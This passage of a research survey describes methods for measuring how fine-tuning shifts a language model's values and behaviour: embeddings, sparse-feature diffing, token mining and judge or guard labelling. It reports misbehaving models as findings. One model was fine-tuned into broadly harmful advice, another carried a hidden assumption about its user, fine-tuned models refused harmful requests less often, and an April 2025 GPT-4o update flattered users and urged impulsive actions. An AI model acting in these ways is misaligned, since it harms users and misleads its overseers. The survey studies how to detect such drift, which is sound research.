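Stronger support comes from *Where Do LLM Values Come From?*, a 2026 study of whether training data alone can predict how a model's values will change. It tested Olmo-3-7B-Instruct, whose training data and intermediate versions are public, on 43,960 questions. Each question forces the model to choose implicitly between two of 265 values, such as playfulness or sensitivity to mental health. A judge model scored the answers, and the scores gave a ranking of the values before and after each stage of training.

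One of the prediction methods used text embeddings. For supervised fine-tuning, it subtracted the embedding of the response the model would have given anyway from the embedding of the training response. For preference training, it subtracted the embedding of the rejected response from that of the preferred one. It then projected these differences onto a direction for each value, derived from example responses, and averaged the projections over the dataset. A value with a high average should rise in the ranking.

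The predictions correlated positively with the real changes for most of the models tested, which included several besides Olmo. Embeddings worked better than the models' internal activations for supervised fine-tuning but worse for DPO. Embeddings also failed on narrow datasets. For example, training on buggy code lowered some safety-related values, but embeddings could not predict this because the text contained only harmless programming requests. Predictions from activations correlated moderately with the real changes on the same data.

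Much of the success may come from a single trait, the tendency to refuse. In *Where Does Olmo Get Its Values?*, a shorter account of the work, Sun, Conmy and Engels report a rank correlation of 0.741 between the changes they predicted from activations and the actual changes during DPO. They also found that most of the change came from Olmo becoming less likely to refuse, and suspect that their method was mainly detecting this. The embedding method could have benefited in the same way, since refusals differ from other answers in wording as well as in values.

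Unlike a drift measure, the study embedded training data rather than the fine-tuned model's answers, and it looked at movement along directions chosen in advance to represent values. Semantic distance adds up movement in every direction, so it may miss a signal that projecting onto a chosen direction can detect.

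## Embeddings built to register values or nameable differences

Researchers have tried to make embeddings more sensitive to values by retraining the encoder, keeping only some of its directions, or replacing its coordinates with named ones. They have tested these embeddings mostly on people's opinions or on unrelated models, and seldom on one model before and after fine-tuning.

### Training stance against wording

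Blair and colleagues retrained encoders on triplets like those in their hard-triplet test, but built from separate material. A language model wrote opinions on 2,000 political and social issues, and GPT-4o then rewrote a sample of them in the same way as for the test. Blair and colleagues call the method decorrelated preference tuning because it breaks the usual correlation between stance and wording.

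To see why this should help, write the cosine margin as $m_S + \lambda m_\perp$, where $m_S$ is the stance term, $m_\perp$ is the nuisance term and $\lambda$ is the weight on nuisance. Ordinary cosine similarity has $\lambda = 1$. The training loss for a triplet is

$$\ell = \log\left(1 + e^{-(m_S + \lambda m_\perp)}\right)$$

Suppose the stance term is 0.1 and the nuisance term is −0.15. At $\lambda = 1$ the margin is −0.05, so the encoder places the opposing text closer, and the loss is 0.718. At $\lambda = 0.5$ the margin is +0.025, so the encoder orders the texts correctly, and the loss is 0.681.

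Blair and colleagues prove that the same holds on average. They assume that, for any given stance parts, the nuisance term averages zero or less, and sometimes less than zero. The loss falls as the margin grows, so a negative nuisance term makes the expected loss rise as $\lambda$ increases from 0. The loss is also convex in $\lambda$, so it keeps rising. Any weight from 0 up to 1 therefore gives a lower expected loss than cosine similarity. The loss would fall further at a slightly negative weight, but that would reward texts for being worded differently. To avoid this, Blair and colleagues stopped training early, using only 750 triplets and 46 training steps for sentence-T5-XL.

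| Encoder | Natural triplets, before → after (%) | Hard triplets, before → after (%) |
|---|---|---|
| sentence-T5-XL | 65.2 → 68.6 | 48.3 → 80.0 |
| e5-large-v2 | 60.4 → 63.0 | 26.7 → 78.7 |
| BGE-large-en-v1.5 | 59.2 → 61.1 | 6.3 → 32.8 |
| all-mpnet-base-v2 | 57.8 → 58.6 | 8.2 → 27.4 |

The gains are small on natural triplets and large on hard ones, though two of the four encoders still do worse than guessing on the hard triplets. The conflict between stance and wording in the training triplets seems to matter, since training sentence-T5-XL on triplets in which the two agreed raised its hard-triplet score only to 59.3%. GPT-4o classified 913 of the tuned encoder's remaining errors on natural triplets and attributed 61% of them to surface similarity.

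In the earlier example about religion and politics, the tuned encoder gives the reversed opinion a similarity of 0.79 to the original and the reworded one 0.81. The order is now correct, but by just 0.02. If we used this encoder to measure drift, a model that reversed its opinion would be 0.21 from its base model, and one that only rephrased it would be 0.19 away.

### A projection learned from votes

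A projection can remove more of the nuisance, provided that people have voted on the topic. Blair and colleagues left sentence-T5-XL unchanged and learned a matrix $L$ that reduces each embedding to 20 numbers. They fitted it so that the distance

$$\left\|L^\top\psi(a) - L^\top\psi(x)\right\|^2$$

is smaller for statements $x$ that the writer of text $a$ rated more favorably. With a separate matrix for each of the 11 datasets, accuracy was 77.6% on natural triplets and 81.1% on hard ones, although the fit used no hard triplets. About 50 labeled triplets per topic were enough to beat the tuned encoder on natural data. In the religion example, the reworded opinion now has a similarity of 0.99 to the original and the reversed one −0.74.

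A nonlinear map did worse on both kinds of triplet, which suggests that the original embedding already held the preference information in a simple form. The two methods also work well together. A projection fitted on top of the tuned encoder got 87.4% of the hard triplets and 78.0% of the natural ones right.

To measure drift, one could apply $L^\top$ to the difference between the two models' mean embeddings. But triplets test only whether distances are in the right order, and a drift figure also depends on their size. A survey about abortion, in which participants rated statements from 0 to 6, provides some evidence on size. The rank correlation between ratings and similarity was 0.415 with the original encoder, 0.544 with the tuned one and 0.721 with the projection. All of this evidence comes from opinions written by people. Chatbot answers are often longer, with lists and balanced arguments,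 and the rewrites varied vocabulary, framing and sentence structure rather than those features.

### UniVaR

Cahyawijaya, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *High-Dimension Human Value Representation in Large Language Models*, trained an encoder on language models' answers. They took 87 values from the social science literature, such as individualism versus collectivism, and generated 4,296 questions meant to elicit them. After paraphrasing the questions and translating them into 25 languages, they collected about a million question-and-answer pairs and translated them all into English.

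Cahyawijaya and colleagues train their encoder, UniVaR, to place two sets of answers close together if they come from the same model in the same language, and far apart if the model or language differs. The questions differ between the two sets, so topic helps little in matching them. They assume that what matching sets have in common is mostly the model's values. They treat one model in two languages as having two sets of values, because models tend to answer value questions differently in different languages.

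Two tests of UniVaR measured how well its embeddings could be used to identify which of 127 combinations of model and language had produced an answer. One used the answer's nearest neighbors in the embedding space, and the other used a linear classifier trained on the embeddings.

| Encoder | Nearest neighbors, correct (%) | Linear classifier, correct (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 0.8 | 0.8 |
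| Nomic Embed, from which UniVaR was trained | 1.0 | 7.1 |
| LaBSE, the best of seven ordinary encoders | 4.0 | 11.8 |
| UniVaR | 20.4 | 18.7 |

UniVaR's lead is much smaller with the linear classifier. The nearest-neighbor test is more relevant here because it depends on distances, as a drift measure would.

The correct answer in this test is the name of a model and a language, so a habit that marks all of a model's answers, such as hedging or a stock opening, would help UniVaR as much as a value would. Cahyawijaya and colleagues checked for this with questions unrelated to values, such as programming requests, and UniVaR identified the models much less well. This is reassuring, but UniVaR was trained only on value questions, which alone might explain the worse result. The check would also miss a habit that appears only when a question is about morals, as hedging might.

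Cahyawijaya and colleagues also used DPO to train Phi-2, a small model with mostly English training data, to prefer answers that two other models had given in Chinese over answers given in English. During training, Phi-2's answers moved from the English region toward the Chinese one on a map of UniVaR embeddings. The original Phi-2 said it was "Not very important" that friends and family could rely on it completely, but after 1,000 training steps it said this was very important. By 3,000 steps, some answers had also become clumsy, including one that said laughing at jokes can "promote the promotion of friendship". Because values and style changed together, the movement on the map could come from either. A second fine-tune that changed only Phi-2's style would help separate the two effects.

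### VALUEFLOW

UniVaR's coordinates have no names, so we cannot use a distance in it to identify which value changed. *VALUEFLOW* (Kim, Hyeon and colleagues, 2026) instead organizes its embedding around two existing theories of values, Schwartz's basic values and moral foundations theory, along with lists of duties and rights. Each is a hierarchy of broad categories divided into narrower ones. Seven language models assigned texts to places in these hierarchies, and people settled the cases on which the models could not agree.

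The embedding, HIVES, is trained in two stages. The first moves texts closer together if they share a branch of a hierarchy and both support or both oppose the value. Arguments for and against a value therefore count as different even if they share a topic. The second stage lines up the four hierarchies by pulling each text toward plain-language descriptions of particular values, rights and duties, and toward one of 274 shared anchors, which are general situations such as helping others or restricting someone's freedom.

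VALUEFLOW measures the strength of a value separately, with a score from −10 to 10. Judge models compare texts, usually two at a time, and pick the one that expresses the value more strongly. A statistical model then finds the score $\theta$ for each text that best explains the choices. For two texts,

$$P(a \text{ ranks above } b) = \frac{e^{\theta_a}}{e^{\theta_a} + e^{\theta_b}}$$

The method then rescales the scores to a range of −10 to 10. It scores a new response by comparing it with texts that already have scores. Kim and colleagues compared this method with asking a judge model for a number directly.

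| | Direct rating | Ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Average change when the judge's prompt is reworded (points) | 3.6 | 2.3 |
| Texts that some judges score positive and others negative (%) | 48 | 29 |
| Agreement with human labels on for or against (%) | 82.5 | 86.8 |
| Agreement with human labels on which text is stronger (%) | 77.4 | 84.2 |

Ranking is better on every row, but rewording the prompt still changes a score by 2.3 points on average. A two-point shift in one response's score after fine-tuning would therefore mean little. Averaging over many responses would help, but it wouldn't remove errors that the judge makes consistently.

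Kim and colleagues used the scores to test how well ten models express a requested value at a requested strength. To measure drift, one could compare the average score for each value before and after fine-tuning, which would show which values changed and in which direction. But the method fits each value separately, so a three-point change in fairness may not equal a three-point change in loyalty, and adding them into one distance would be arbitrary. A single score also can't distinguish two responses that support freedom equally strongly for opposite reasons.

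### Features with names

Sparse autoencoders let researchers name the coordinates without first choosing a list of values. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns to rewrite a language model's internal state as a combination of a few features from a very long list. Because only a few features are active at once, each tends to correspond to something recognizable, such as mentions of dogs. A language model is then given some phrases that activate a feature and some that don't, and it generates a name for the feature.

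Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, feed each response to a "reader" model, Llama 3.3 70B, and record the highest activation of each of 65,536 features in the text. The same reader can process responses from any model, including closed ones. To compare two models, Jiang and colleagues calculate the share of each model's responses in which each feature is active and subtract one share from the other. They then relabel the 200 features with the largest differences, have a language model summarize them as up to ten hypotheses, and have a judge model check each hypothesis against the responses.

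In the car ban example, suppose there is one feature for bulleted lists and another for support of the ban. Tune A, which reversed the style, raises the first by 80 percentage points, and Tune B, which reversed the stance, lowers the second by 60 points. Each tune leaves the other feature unchanged. The two changes are now measured separately, whereas an ordinary embedding measured both with a single distance.

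Jiang and colleagues found that Grok-4 resolved ambiguities in prompts 20 percentage points more often than nine other leading models. They also compared LLaVA-Next, a model for images and text, with Vicuna-7B, the language model it was fine-tuned from. LLaVA-Next used more sarcasm (by 5 points) and more often inserted stray words such as "nobody" (by 8.6 points). In one case, it politely declined a sexual request and then added that nobody likes a dirty talker. From GPT-3.5-turbo to GPT-5, OpenAI's models increasingly acknowledged trade-offs in their answers.

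The features can also reveal changes that depend on the prompt. In the data used to fine-tune Tulu 3 from Llama-3.1-8B, answers to mathematical prompts with lists often included "I hope it is correct". When Jiang and colleagues tested Tulu 3 on new prompts, it used the phrase too, sometimes even for programming questions, especially ones that had several parts and a named character. Meta's own fine-tune of Llama-3.1-8B never used it.

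These embeddings record only each feature's highest activation, which discards how often the feature occurs and where. An answer that raises an argument in order to reject it may therefore have a similar embedding to one that endorses it. The reader also received only the responses, without the questions, and "Yes, you should do it" means different things after different questions.

### Asking a language model to describe the difference

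A simpler method is to show a language model both responses and ask how they differ. Jiang and colleagues compared two versions of this approach with their own method, and found that sparse features revealed larger differences at one-eighth to one-half of the cost. Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026) built a better version in *Simple LLM Baselines Are Competitive for Model Diffing* and reached a different conclusion.

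Kempf and colleagues used a language model to list the differences between two models' responses to each of 1,000 WildChat prompts. An encoder grouped similar descriptions, and the language model summarized each group as a hypothesis, such as "provides short and concise answers". They also improved Jiang and colleagues' sparse-feature method by giving the reader model the prompt as well as the response. A judge model tested the hypotheses from both methods on 500 new prompts. Frequency is the share of prompts on which a hypothesis applies to either model, and accuracy is how often, in those cases, it points to the right model.

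The sparse features and the language model did about equally well on the frequency, accuracy and interestingness of their hypotheses, but the language model's descriptions were more abstract. When comparing two versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, for example, the language model reported that one used more tables, while the sparse features led to a hypothesis about pipe and hyphen characters.

The clearest test of a value-relevant change used a Qwen model that had been fine-tuned on risky financial advice and had become harmful more broadly. Both methods found this change. The language model's hypothesis about harmful advice was 100% accurate but applied to only 3.4% of prompts. Its hypothesis that the fine-tuned model gave shorter answers was 94.2% accurate and applied to 82.6%. Jiang and colleagues rank hypotheses by the difference in frequency between the models, which gives shorter answers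 a score of 0.73 and harmful advice 0.034, so a reader still has to decide which differences matter.

Kempf and colleagues scored hypotheses separately on accuracy and frequency partly for this reason. Sparse features are still useful for picking up small details that a language model may omit as too minor. But the result removes much of the reason to use them to find changes in values, where the goal is usually a plain description.

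### High similarity and diverging features

Comparing features can also lead to the opposite conclusion from ordinary cosine similarity. In *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning*, Chopra (2026) fine-tuned the small chat model Gemma 3 1B separately on four tasks, including logical inference, school mathematics and refusing harmful requests. He ran the same texts through the model before and after training and compared its activations, the vectors inside the model. He then passed both sets of activations through a sparse autoencoder trained on the original model and compared the resulting features.

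| Fine-tuned on logical inference | Layer 7 | Layer 13 | Layer 22 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine similarity of activations | 0.996 | 0.992 | 0.960 |
| Cosine similarity of sparse features | 0.874 | 0.830 | 0.557 |

The model barely changed according to the first row, but changed a great deal in its later layers according to the second. A toy example shows how both can be true. Suppose an activation goes from (10, 1, 0) to (10, 0, 1). The cosine similarity is 0.99 because the large first number is the same in both. If we subtract that shared part, the similarity is 0. A sparse autoencoder does something similar, since it subtracts a fixed vector and sets weak features to zero. A cosine similarity of 0.96 is also less close than it sounds, since the difference between two such vectors of equal length is 28% as long as either of them.

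The second row is not necessarily correct. The autoencoder learned its features from the original model and may fit the fine-tuned model's activations poorly, which would lower the similarity even if little of the meaning had changed. It would help to know how far the features move under a random disturbance of the same size. Chopra also reports that training disrupted unrelated features, such as computer code features after training on logical inference, but that result concerns four features out of ten in one small model.

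Neither row measures behavioral drift, because both compare activations on fixed texts rather than responses. The results still matter for monitoring a model's activations for misalignment, because a high raw similarity is weak evidence that nothing relevant has changed.

### Changes that nobody anticipated

Any space built for chosen values will miss some other changes in behavior. If $L$ keeps 20 directions that predict votes on abortion, a change in any other direction does not affect the distance, however large it is. VALUEFLOW covers far more values, but it would register a new habit of flattering users or concealing mistakes only as far as the habit affected the scores for listed values. UniVaR is less restricted because it learns whatever distinguishes models on value questions, though it would still probably miss a change that appears only in, say, programming.

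Open-ended comparison removes the need to choose values in advance, but a sparse autoencoder can only identify features it has learned. The one Jiang and colleagues used had descriptions for 61,521 of its 65,536 features. They suggest the rest may be missing because the autoencoder's developer had removed many features related to harm, which are among those a safety researcher would most want.

The prompts are a more serious limit, because comparing responses can't reveal a change that doesn't appear in them. Kempf and colleagues also tested a Gemma model fine-tuned to assume, without saying so, that its user was a woman. Neither method detected this assumption, although it appeared when they asked the model what to wear to a wedding. Only 57 of the 1,000 WildChat prompts were well suited to revealing it. Even on those, with 200 responses per prompt from each model, fewer than 7% of responses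 assumed a female user, and the two models did not differ significantly.

*Diff Mining* (Kocher, West and colleagues, 2026) gets around part of this problem by looking at tokens that the model almost never writes. The method runs the base and fine-tuned models on ordinary web text. At each position, it finds the tokens whose logits (scores before conversion to probabilities) rose most after fine-tuning, then counts which tokens appear most often across positions. For instance, fine-tuning a model on documents about baking cakes may raise the score of "cake" even in text about something else.

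This can reveal changes that barely affect KL divergence. If a token's probability rises from one in 100 million to one in a million, its logit rises by about 4.6 relative to the others, but the change adds less than 0.00001 nats to the KL divergence from tuned to base model. When Kempf and colleagues looked for the tokens on which the two Gemini versions diverged most by KL, they mainly found formatting differences, such as single versus double dollar signs around equations.

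On models with implanted biases, Diff Mining found tokens related to more than a third of the biases without any targeted questions. It also worked when the fine-tuning data contained twice as much ordinary text as text on the target topic. This is real progress on the objection, though the method missed nearly two thirds of the biases. It also needs both models' logits, so it doesn't work on most closed models.

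A list of tokens reveals a topic better than a stance. Kocher and colleagues could tell from words such as "Cake" and "Bakery" that one model's training had concerned baking. The training had taught the model false facts about baking, but the words alone do not show which ones. Likewise, we could not tell from a rise in "immigration" whether a model had come to favor immigration or oppose it. We would have to ask the model about immigration and have someone judge the answers.

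## Change as judged by people and by judge models

We can measure drift by having people or a judge model label both models' responses to the same prompts, then comparing how often each label occurs. The labels can isolate the specific change of interest, such as a move from neutrality to support for immigration, whereas KL divergence and embedding distance combine it with every other change. But the result depends on the labeller, and a judge may respond to the style of a fine-tuned model's responses as well as their content.

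### Stance distributions

Bhatia and colleagues used this method to follow a model's stances through training. They took 550 value-laden questions, 50 on each of 11 topics, from PRISM, a collection of prompts written by people in 75 countries. At each checkpoint, the model answered every question five times, and GPT-4o classified each answer as supporting the topic, opposing it or neutral. They used GPT-4o's probabilities for the three options rather than its single choice, so an ambiguous answer could count as 0.6 support and 0.4 neutral.

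Averaging over the 250 answers on a topic $T$ gives the model's stance distribution $v(T)$, which consists of three probabilities that sum to 1. The drift magnitude for a stance $s$ is the change in its probability:

$$M_s(T) = v_{\text{tuned}}(T)_s - v_{\text{base}}(T)_s$$

The drift time measures how early the change happens:

$$\eta_s(T) = \frac{\text{steps until } v(T)_s \text{ is within the 95\% confidence interval of its extreme value}}{\text{total training steps}}$$

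The extreme value is the highest or lowest probability the stance reaches during training. A drift time is uninformative when the magnitude is close to zero, because the extreme is then probably noise. In one PPO run, the probabilities of support and neutrality on family values both changed by 0.00, yet their drift times were 0.23 and 0.79.

Drift magnitude has a noise floor too. If every answer were an independent coin toss between two stances, two sets of 250 answers from the same model would differ by up to about 0.09 in 95% of comparisons. The real noise floor should be lower, because a model tends to take the same stance each time it is asked a given question. Averaging over questions can also hide changes. If a model became more supportive on half the immigration questions and equally less supportive on the other half, the drift magnitude would be zero.

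Two authors checked a sample of 100 answers and agreed with GPT-4o's labels on 92% of them. They apparently saw those labels while checking, which is an easier test to pass than comparison with labels people assigned independently. Gemini 2.5 Pro labelled 25,000 answers and agreed with GPT-4o on 93%, so the results depend little on which of the two models is the judge, although both could make the same mistakes.

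The wording of the labels may matter more than the choice of judge. For some topics, GPT-4o had to decide whether an answer supported something as vague as "family and relationship values". In one experiment, Bhatia and colleagues trained the same Llama model once toward inclusive family values and once toward traditional ones. The probability of "support" rose by 0.21 in the first case and 0.18 in the second, probably because both kinds of answer support family values of some sort.

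### What changed the stances

Supervised fine-tuning set most stances, and it did so early. After training on WildChat, Llama-3-3B's neutral answers on immigration rose by 0.38, with a drift time of only 0.09. The stances largely followed the training data. GPT-4o labelled 72.3% of the relevant WildChat conversations neutral and 67% of the relevant Alpaca examples supportive.

The "neutral" label, however, covers both refusals and balanced discussion. In a sample of 500 neutral WildChat conversations, 62% contained refusals and 38% contained balanced discussion. Fine-tuning that replaced balanced discussion with refusals would therefore leave the stance distribution unchanged, even though a change in what a model refuses is relevant to its values.

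Bhatia and colleagues say that preference optimization on standard data has a minimal effect, but they report some sizable shifts after training on UltraFeedback, a widely used preference dataset.

| Largest change in the probability of any stance | PPO | DPO | SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abortion | 0.05 | 0.13 | 0.11 |
| Immigration | 0.11 | 0.12 | 0.18 |
| Climate change action | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.27 |

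The shifts of 0.20 and 0.27, both toward support for climate action, are unlikely to be due to sampling noise. They are also larger than the 0.15 increase in support for immigration that supervised fine-tuning on Alpaca produced, though the topics differ. The evidence suggests a smaller effect than that of supervised fine-tuning on WildChat, rather than almost no effect.

On the pairs built to disagree in stance, DPO raised the WildChat-trained Llama model's probability of opposing abortion by 0.90. On the same pairs, PPO changed no stance by more than 0.14, which Bhatia and colleagues attribute to its KL penalty. They also report that PPO changed stances by up to 0.54 in models first trained on Alpaca. But the drift magnitudes for Llama and Qwen in that experiment are identical, so at least one set must be wrong.

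### When a judge's errors cancel

A judge that makes mistakes can still measure a change fairly well, provided it makes them at the same rates before and after fine-tuning. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, work with a judge's sensitivity $q_1$, the probability that it applies a label where the label belongs, and its specificity $q_0$, the probability that it withholds the label where it does not belong. If the true share of responses with the label is $\theta$, the expected measured share is

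$$p = (q_1 + q_0 - 1)\,\theta + (1 - q_0)$$

Subtracting the base model's share from the fine-tuned model's removes the constant term:

$$p_{\text{tuned}} - p_{\text{base}} = (q_1 + q_0 - 1)(\theta_{\text{tuned}} - \theta_{\text{base}})$$

If a judge has a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7, and the true share of harmful answers rises from 5% to 20%, the share it labels harmful rises from 33% to 42%. Both measured levels are far too high, but the measured change is only 9 points when the real one is 15. As long as the judge's error rates stay constant and it does better than chance, its errors can shrink a change but can't create or reverse one.

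That protection disappears if fine-tuning changes the error rates. If 5% of the base model's answers are harmful, a judge with a sensitivity of 0.8 and a specificity of 0.98 on those answers flags 5.9% of them. If the fine-tuned model is no more harmful but writes in a style that lowers the judge's specificity to 0.90, the judge flags 13.5% of its answers.

To correct for errors, one can have people label a sample, estimate $q_1$ and $q_0$ from it, and solve the first equation for $\theta$:

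$$\theta \approx \frac{p - (1 - q_0)}{q_1 - (1 - q_0)}$$

Lee and colleagues find that about 200 labelled examples are enough for a confidence interval narrower than 0.1 when the judge has a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7 and reports a share of 0.3. The correction works even if the labelled sample and the test set contain different shares of harmful answers, but not if the judge's error rates differ between them. Measuring drift therefore requires labelled samples from both models, since the judge's error rates on the base model's answers may not apply to the fine-tuned model's.

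Constant errors can also make two models look more alike than they are. Google DeepMind compared its SFT-only Gemini models with the production versions, in one test by using judge models to label their answers to 50,000 real user prompts. The team warns that many of the judges' positives on those prompts are probably false. If most are false for both models, the two rates of positives will be similar whatever the models do, so the similar rates on this test are weak evidence that the models behave alike.

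### A guard and four readers

Nikkumbh, Kang and Pham (2026), in *Lost in Refusal*, tested whether a guard's errors stay constant after harmless fine-tuning. They trained Tiny Aya Global, a multilingual chat model with 3.35 billion parameters, on 600 harmless instructions in each of English, Korean and Chinese, and repeated the training with three random seeds. The model answered 291 harmful requests in each language before and after training, and the guard Qwen3Guard labelled the answers. Nikkumbh and colleagues counted an answer as flagged if it was labelled unsafe or controversial.

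The share of flagged Korean answers rose from 5.2% to 17.9%, while the English share showed no detectable change (+0.9 points, 95% interval −1.8 to +3.8). The rise did not depend on Korean training data, since the Korean share reached about 18% even after training on only English and Chinese. Poor-quality Korean data may still have contributed when it was used.

Four native or fluent readers of Korean read answers from one of the three training runs. One was an author of the paper, and the other three, here called A, B and C, were native speakers from outside the team. The reading sheets hid which model wrote each answer, because the readers' judgments would have been weak evidence if they had known.

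| Reader | Prompts | Reader marked unsafe, before → after | Guard flagged, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Author, first sheet | 94 | 1 → 5 | 2 → 11 |
| Author, second sheet | 145 | 5 → 11 | 6 → 18 |
| Outside reader A | 225 | 11 → 28 | 13 → 54 |
| Outside reader B | 150 | 26 → 52 | 12 → 53 |
| Outside reader C | 150 | 12 → 39 | 12 → 53 |

The outside readers' sheets deliberately included every prompt on which the guard's verdict had changed, so Nikkumbh and colleagues weighted the results to represent all 291 prompts. They estimate a rise of 6.0 points for reader A, 10.4 for B and 9.6 for C, against 14.1 for the guard. All three readers confirmed the rise, but theirs were about 40% to 75% as large as the guard's.

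The author marked more answers unsafe after fine-tuning on both sheets, but neither increase was statistically significant (p = 0.22 and p = 0.07). The increases were 44% and 50% as large as the guard's on the same prompts, which is close to reader A's result. The author's readings therefore look more like a small sample of the same effect than like evidence against it.

The author's marks also show how the guard's errors changed. Before the model was fine-tuned, the guard flagged 4 of the 245 answers the author considered safe (1.6%) and 5 of the 11 the author considered unsafe. Afterward, it flagged 15 of 224 safe answers (6.7%) and 17 of 20 unsafe ones. If the author's marks are correct, the guard's specificity fell and its sensitivity rose, and both changes exaggerate the increase in harm. The counts are small, especially for unsafe answers.

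The blinding was imperfect too. The 256-token limit cut off 34% of the base model's Korean answers but only 8% of the fine-tuned model's, so a reader could often guess the model from an answer's length. The author also knew which result the team expected. On 40 English prompts, B's count of unsafe answers fell from 10 for the base model to 7 for the fine-tuned model, and C's fell from 7 to 5, which suggests that B and C did not simply mark fine-tuned answers more harshly.

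### Separating harm from the guard's reaction

A guard that responds only to harm should flag few answers to harmless prompts, and fine-tuning should have little effect on that rate. Qwen3Guard flagged 5.6% of Tiny Aya's Korean answers to harmless prompts before fine-tuning and 11.1% after. If that whole 5.5-point increase were a reaction to the fine-tuned model's manner, the rise in flagged answers to harmful requests would shrink from 12.7 points to 7.2, or 57% of the original figure. This is within the range of the outside readers.

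The subtraction is only a rough check, though. The harmless prompts are designed to resemble harmful ones, so a model that refuses less will answer more of them, and nobody read those answers. In English and Chinese, flags rose more on harmless prompts than on harmful ones, so subtracting would imply that the model became safer, even though its refusals of harmful requests fell by 5.3 points in English and 8.1 in Chinese.

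The guard's reaction also depends on the fine-tune. When Nikkumbh and colleagues trained the model to summarize news instead, flags on harmless Korean prompts did not change on average, while those on harmful Korean requests rose by 4.5 points. One therefore can't measure a guard's bias on one fine-tune and subtract it from the results for another.

To test whether any equally large disturbance would have the same effect, they also made two random changes to the model's weights, each as large in every part of the network as the change from fine-tuning. The guard's Korean rate changed by +0.3 and −0.3 points, neither of which was detectable, compared with +14.1 for the fine-tune from the same training run. The direction of the weight change evidently matters. But the random changes did not lower the model's score on ordinary tasks, whereas the fine-tune did, so they don't rule out general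 damage as a cause.

Nikkumbh and colleagues registered three main predictions in advance: flags would rise more in Korean than in English, a repair method called SafeGrad would reduce the Korean rise, and refusals would fall in Swahili, which was absent from the training data. All three held, but the team had already seen the results for one seed, so they treat only the other two seeds as confirmatory. Everything else is exploratory, including all the human readings, the harmless prompts and the random weight changes.

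Their comparison of repairs shows how a guard's bias could affect the choice between methods. SafeGrad adjusts the training updates so that they conflict less with the model's refusals. Adding five copies of 47 of the model's own refusals to the training data lowered the guard's Korean rate by a further 2.7 points. But no one read the answers from either repair, and the guard may simply be responding to the explicit refusal phrases that the added examples teach the model to use.

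In *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned small chat models on multiple-choice science questions. Some of the models then answered even harmful requests with a single letter, and Llama Guard, a safety classifier, labelled many of these meaningless replies unsafe. For the version of Qwen-3-4B with the best science accuracy, it flagged 48.7% of replies, up from 27.0% before fine-tuning. Vishnubhotla and colleagues suggest that such replies are too unlike Llama Guard's training data, and recommend reporting a measure of coherence alongside any safety score.

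Judges can also disagree because they measure different things. In that study, as training on Alpaca progressed, Llama Guard flagged fewer of the smallest Llama model's answers as harmful, while a compliance judge found that the model complied with more requests. Both results could be correct, since a model can answer a dangerous question safely. However, Vishnubhotla and colleagues suspect that the small model's less coherent answers also made the judges less accurate.

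### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Different kinds of judgment can conflict, as they did when OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, on April 24 and 25, 2025. The update made the model noticeably sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered users and also validated their doubts, fueled anger and urged impulsive actions. By April 27, the company had concluded that the model was misbehaving, and it changed the model's standing instructions that night. It began restoring the previous version the next day.

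OpenAI had three sets of results before the launch. Its offline evaluations, which run a model on fixed datasets, generally looked good, including those that tested behavior. In A/B tests, which give the new version to a small number of users and compare their reactions, people seemed to like it. Among the expert testers, who talk to each new model at length, some said its behavior "felt" slightly off, and some were concerned about its tone and style. OpenAI had not told the testers to look for sycophancy, and no evaluation in the release process tracked it.

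OpenAI launched the update because of the positive results from users, and later called this the wrong decision. The update had added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and OpenAI believes that this and other changes weakened the reward signal that had limited sycophancy. The A/B tests relied on similar reactions from users, which are poor evidence that nothing has gone wrong if training has taught the model to please people. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a shorter statement OpenAI published during the rollback, also says that the company had focused too much on short-term feedback.

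*ELEPHANT* (2025) introduced a measure of how far a model goes to protect a user's self-image, and found that preference datasets used to train models reward this behavior, as thumbs-up ratings do.

People often cite the episode as a reason to trust experienced testers over numbers, and OpenAI now says it will block launches on qualitative concerns even when A/B tests look good. But OpenAI does not say in its account how many testers objected, or how often testers had similar concerns about updates that turned out to be fine, so we can't calculate how reliable their impressions are. The testers were, however, free to notice a change that nobody had defined a label for.

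### The cost and consistency of human readers

People cost more than judge models, which limits how much they can read. One evaluation by Bhatia and colleagues produces 2,750 answers, and a WildChat training run has about a dozen checkpoints, so a person spending ten seconds per answer would need roughly 90 hours to label one run. Ten seconds is already fast, though reader A in *Lost in Refusal* took less, marking 640 answers, some as long as 256 tokens, in at most 72 to 101 minutes.

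Readers also apply different standards. On the same 150 Korean prompts, B marked 26 of the base model's answers unsafe and C marked 12. But after fine-tuning, B's count rose by 26 and C's by 27. Readers who disagree about how many answers are unsafe can therefore still agree on how much that number changed, as long as each keeps the same standard throughout.

On a second model, IBM's Granite 4.1 3B, the judgments also differed on how much fine-tuning changed the model's behavior. The share of Korean answers that the guard marked unsafe rose from 19.2% to 40.3%. The author marked 83 of 150 answers unsafe before fine-tuning and 84 after it. Reader A's count rose from 9 to 14 on 75 prompts, which was not statistically significant. B's rose from 9 to 20 on 50 prompts, and C's from 7 to 15 on 49. On the 100 answers that all four read, the author marked 57 unsafe and the others each marked between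 20 and 29. Nikkumbh and colleagues conclude that the rise on Granite is likely but not established.

Agreement between raters can vary widely from one model to another. The author and reader A gave the same mark to 370 of 378 Tiny Aya answers, but to only 71 of 150 Granite answers. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was at least 0.77 for Tiny Aya and at most 0.10 for Granite.

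These errors also affect estimates of a judge model's sensitivity and specificity, because researchers make those estimates from human labels. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) points out that such estimates measure agreement with the human annotator, not with the truth. Researchers can correct for known human error rates, but only if the annotator and the judge err independently on answers with the same true label. That assumption fails if, for example, a confident tone misleads both.

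### Changes that single answers do not reveal

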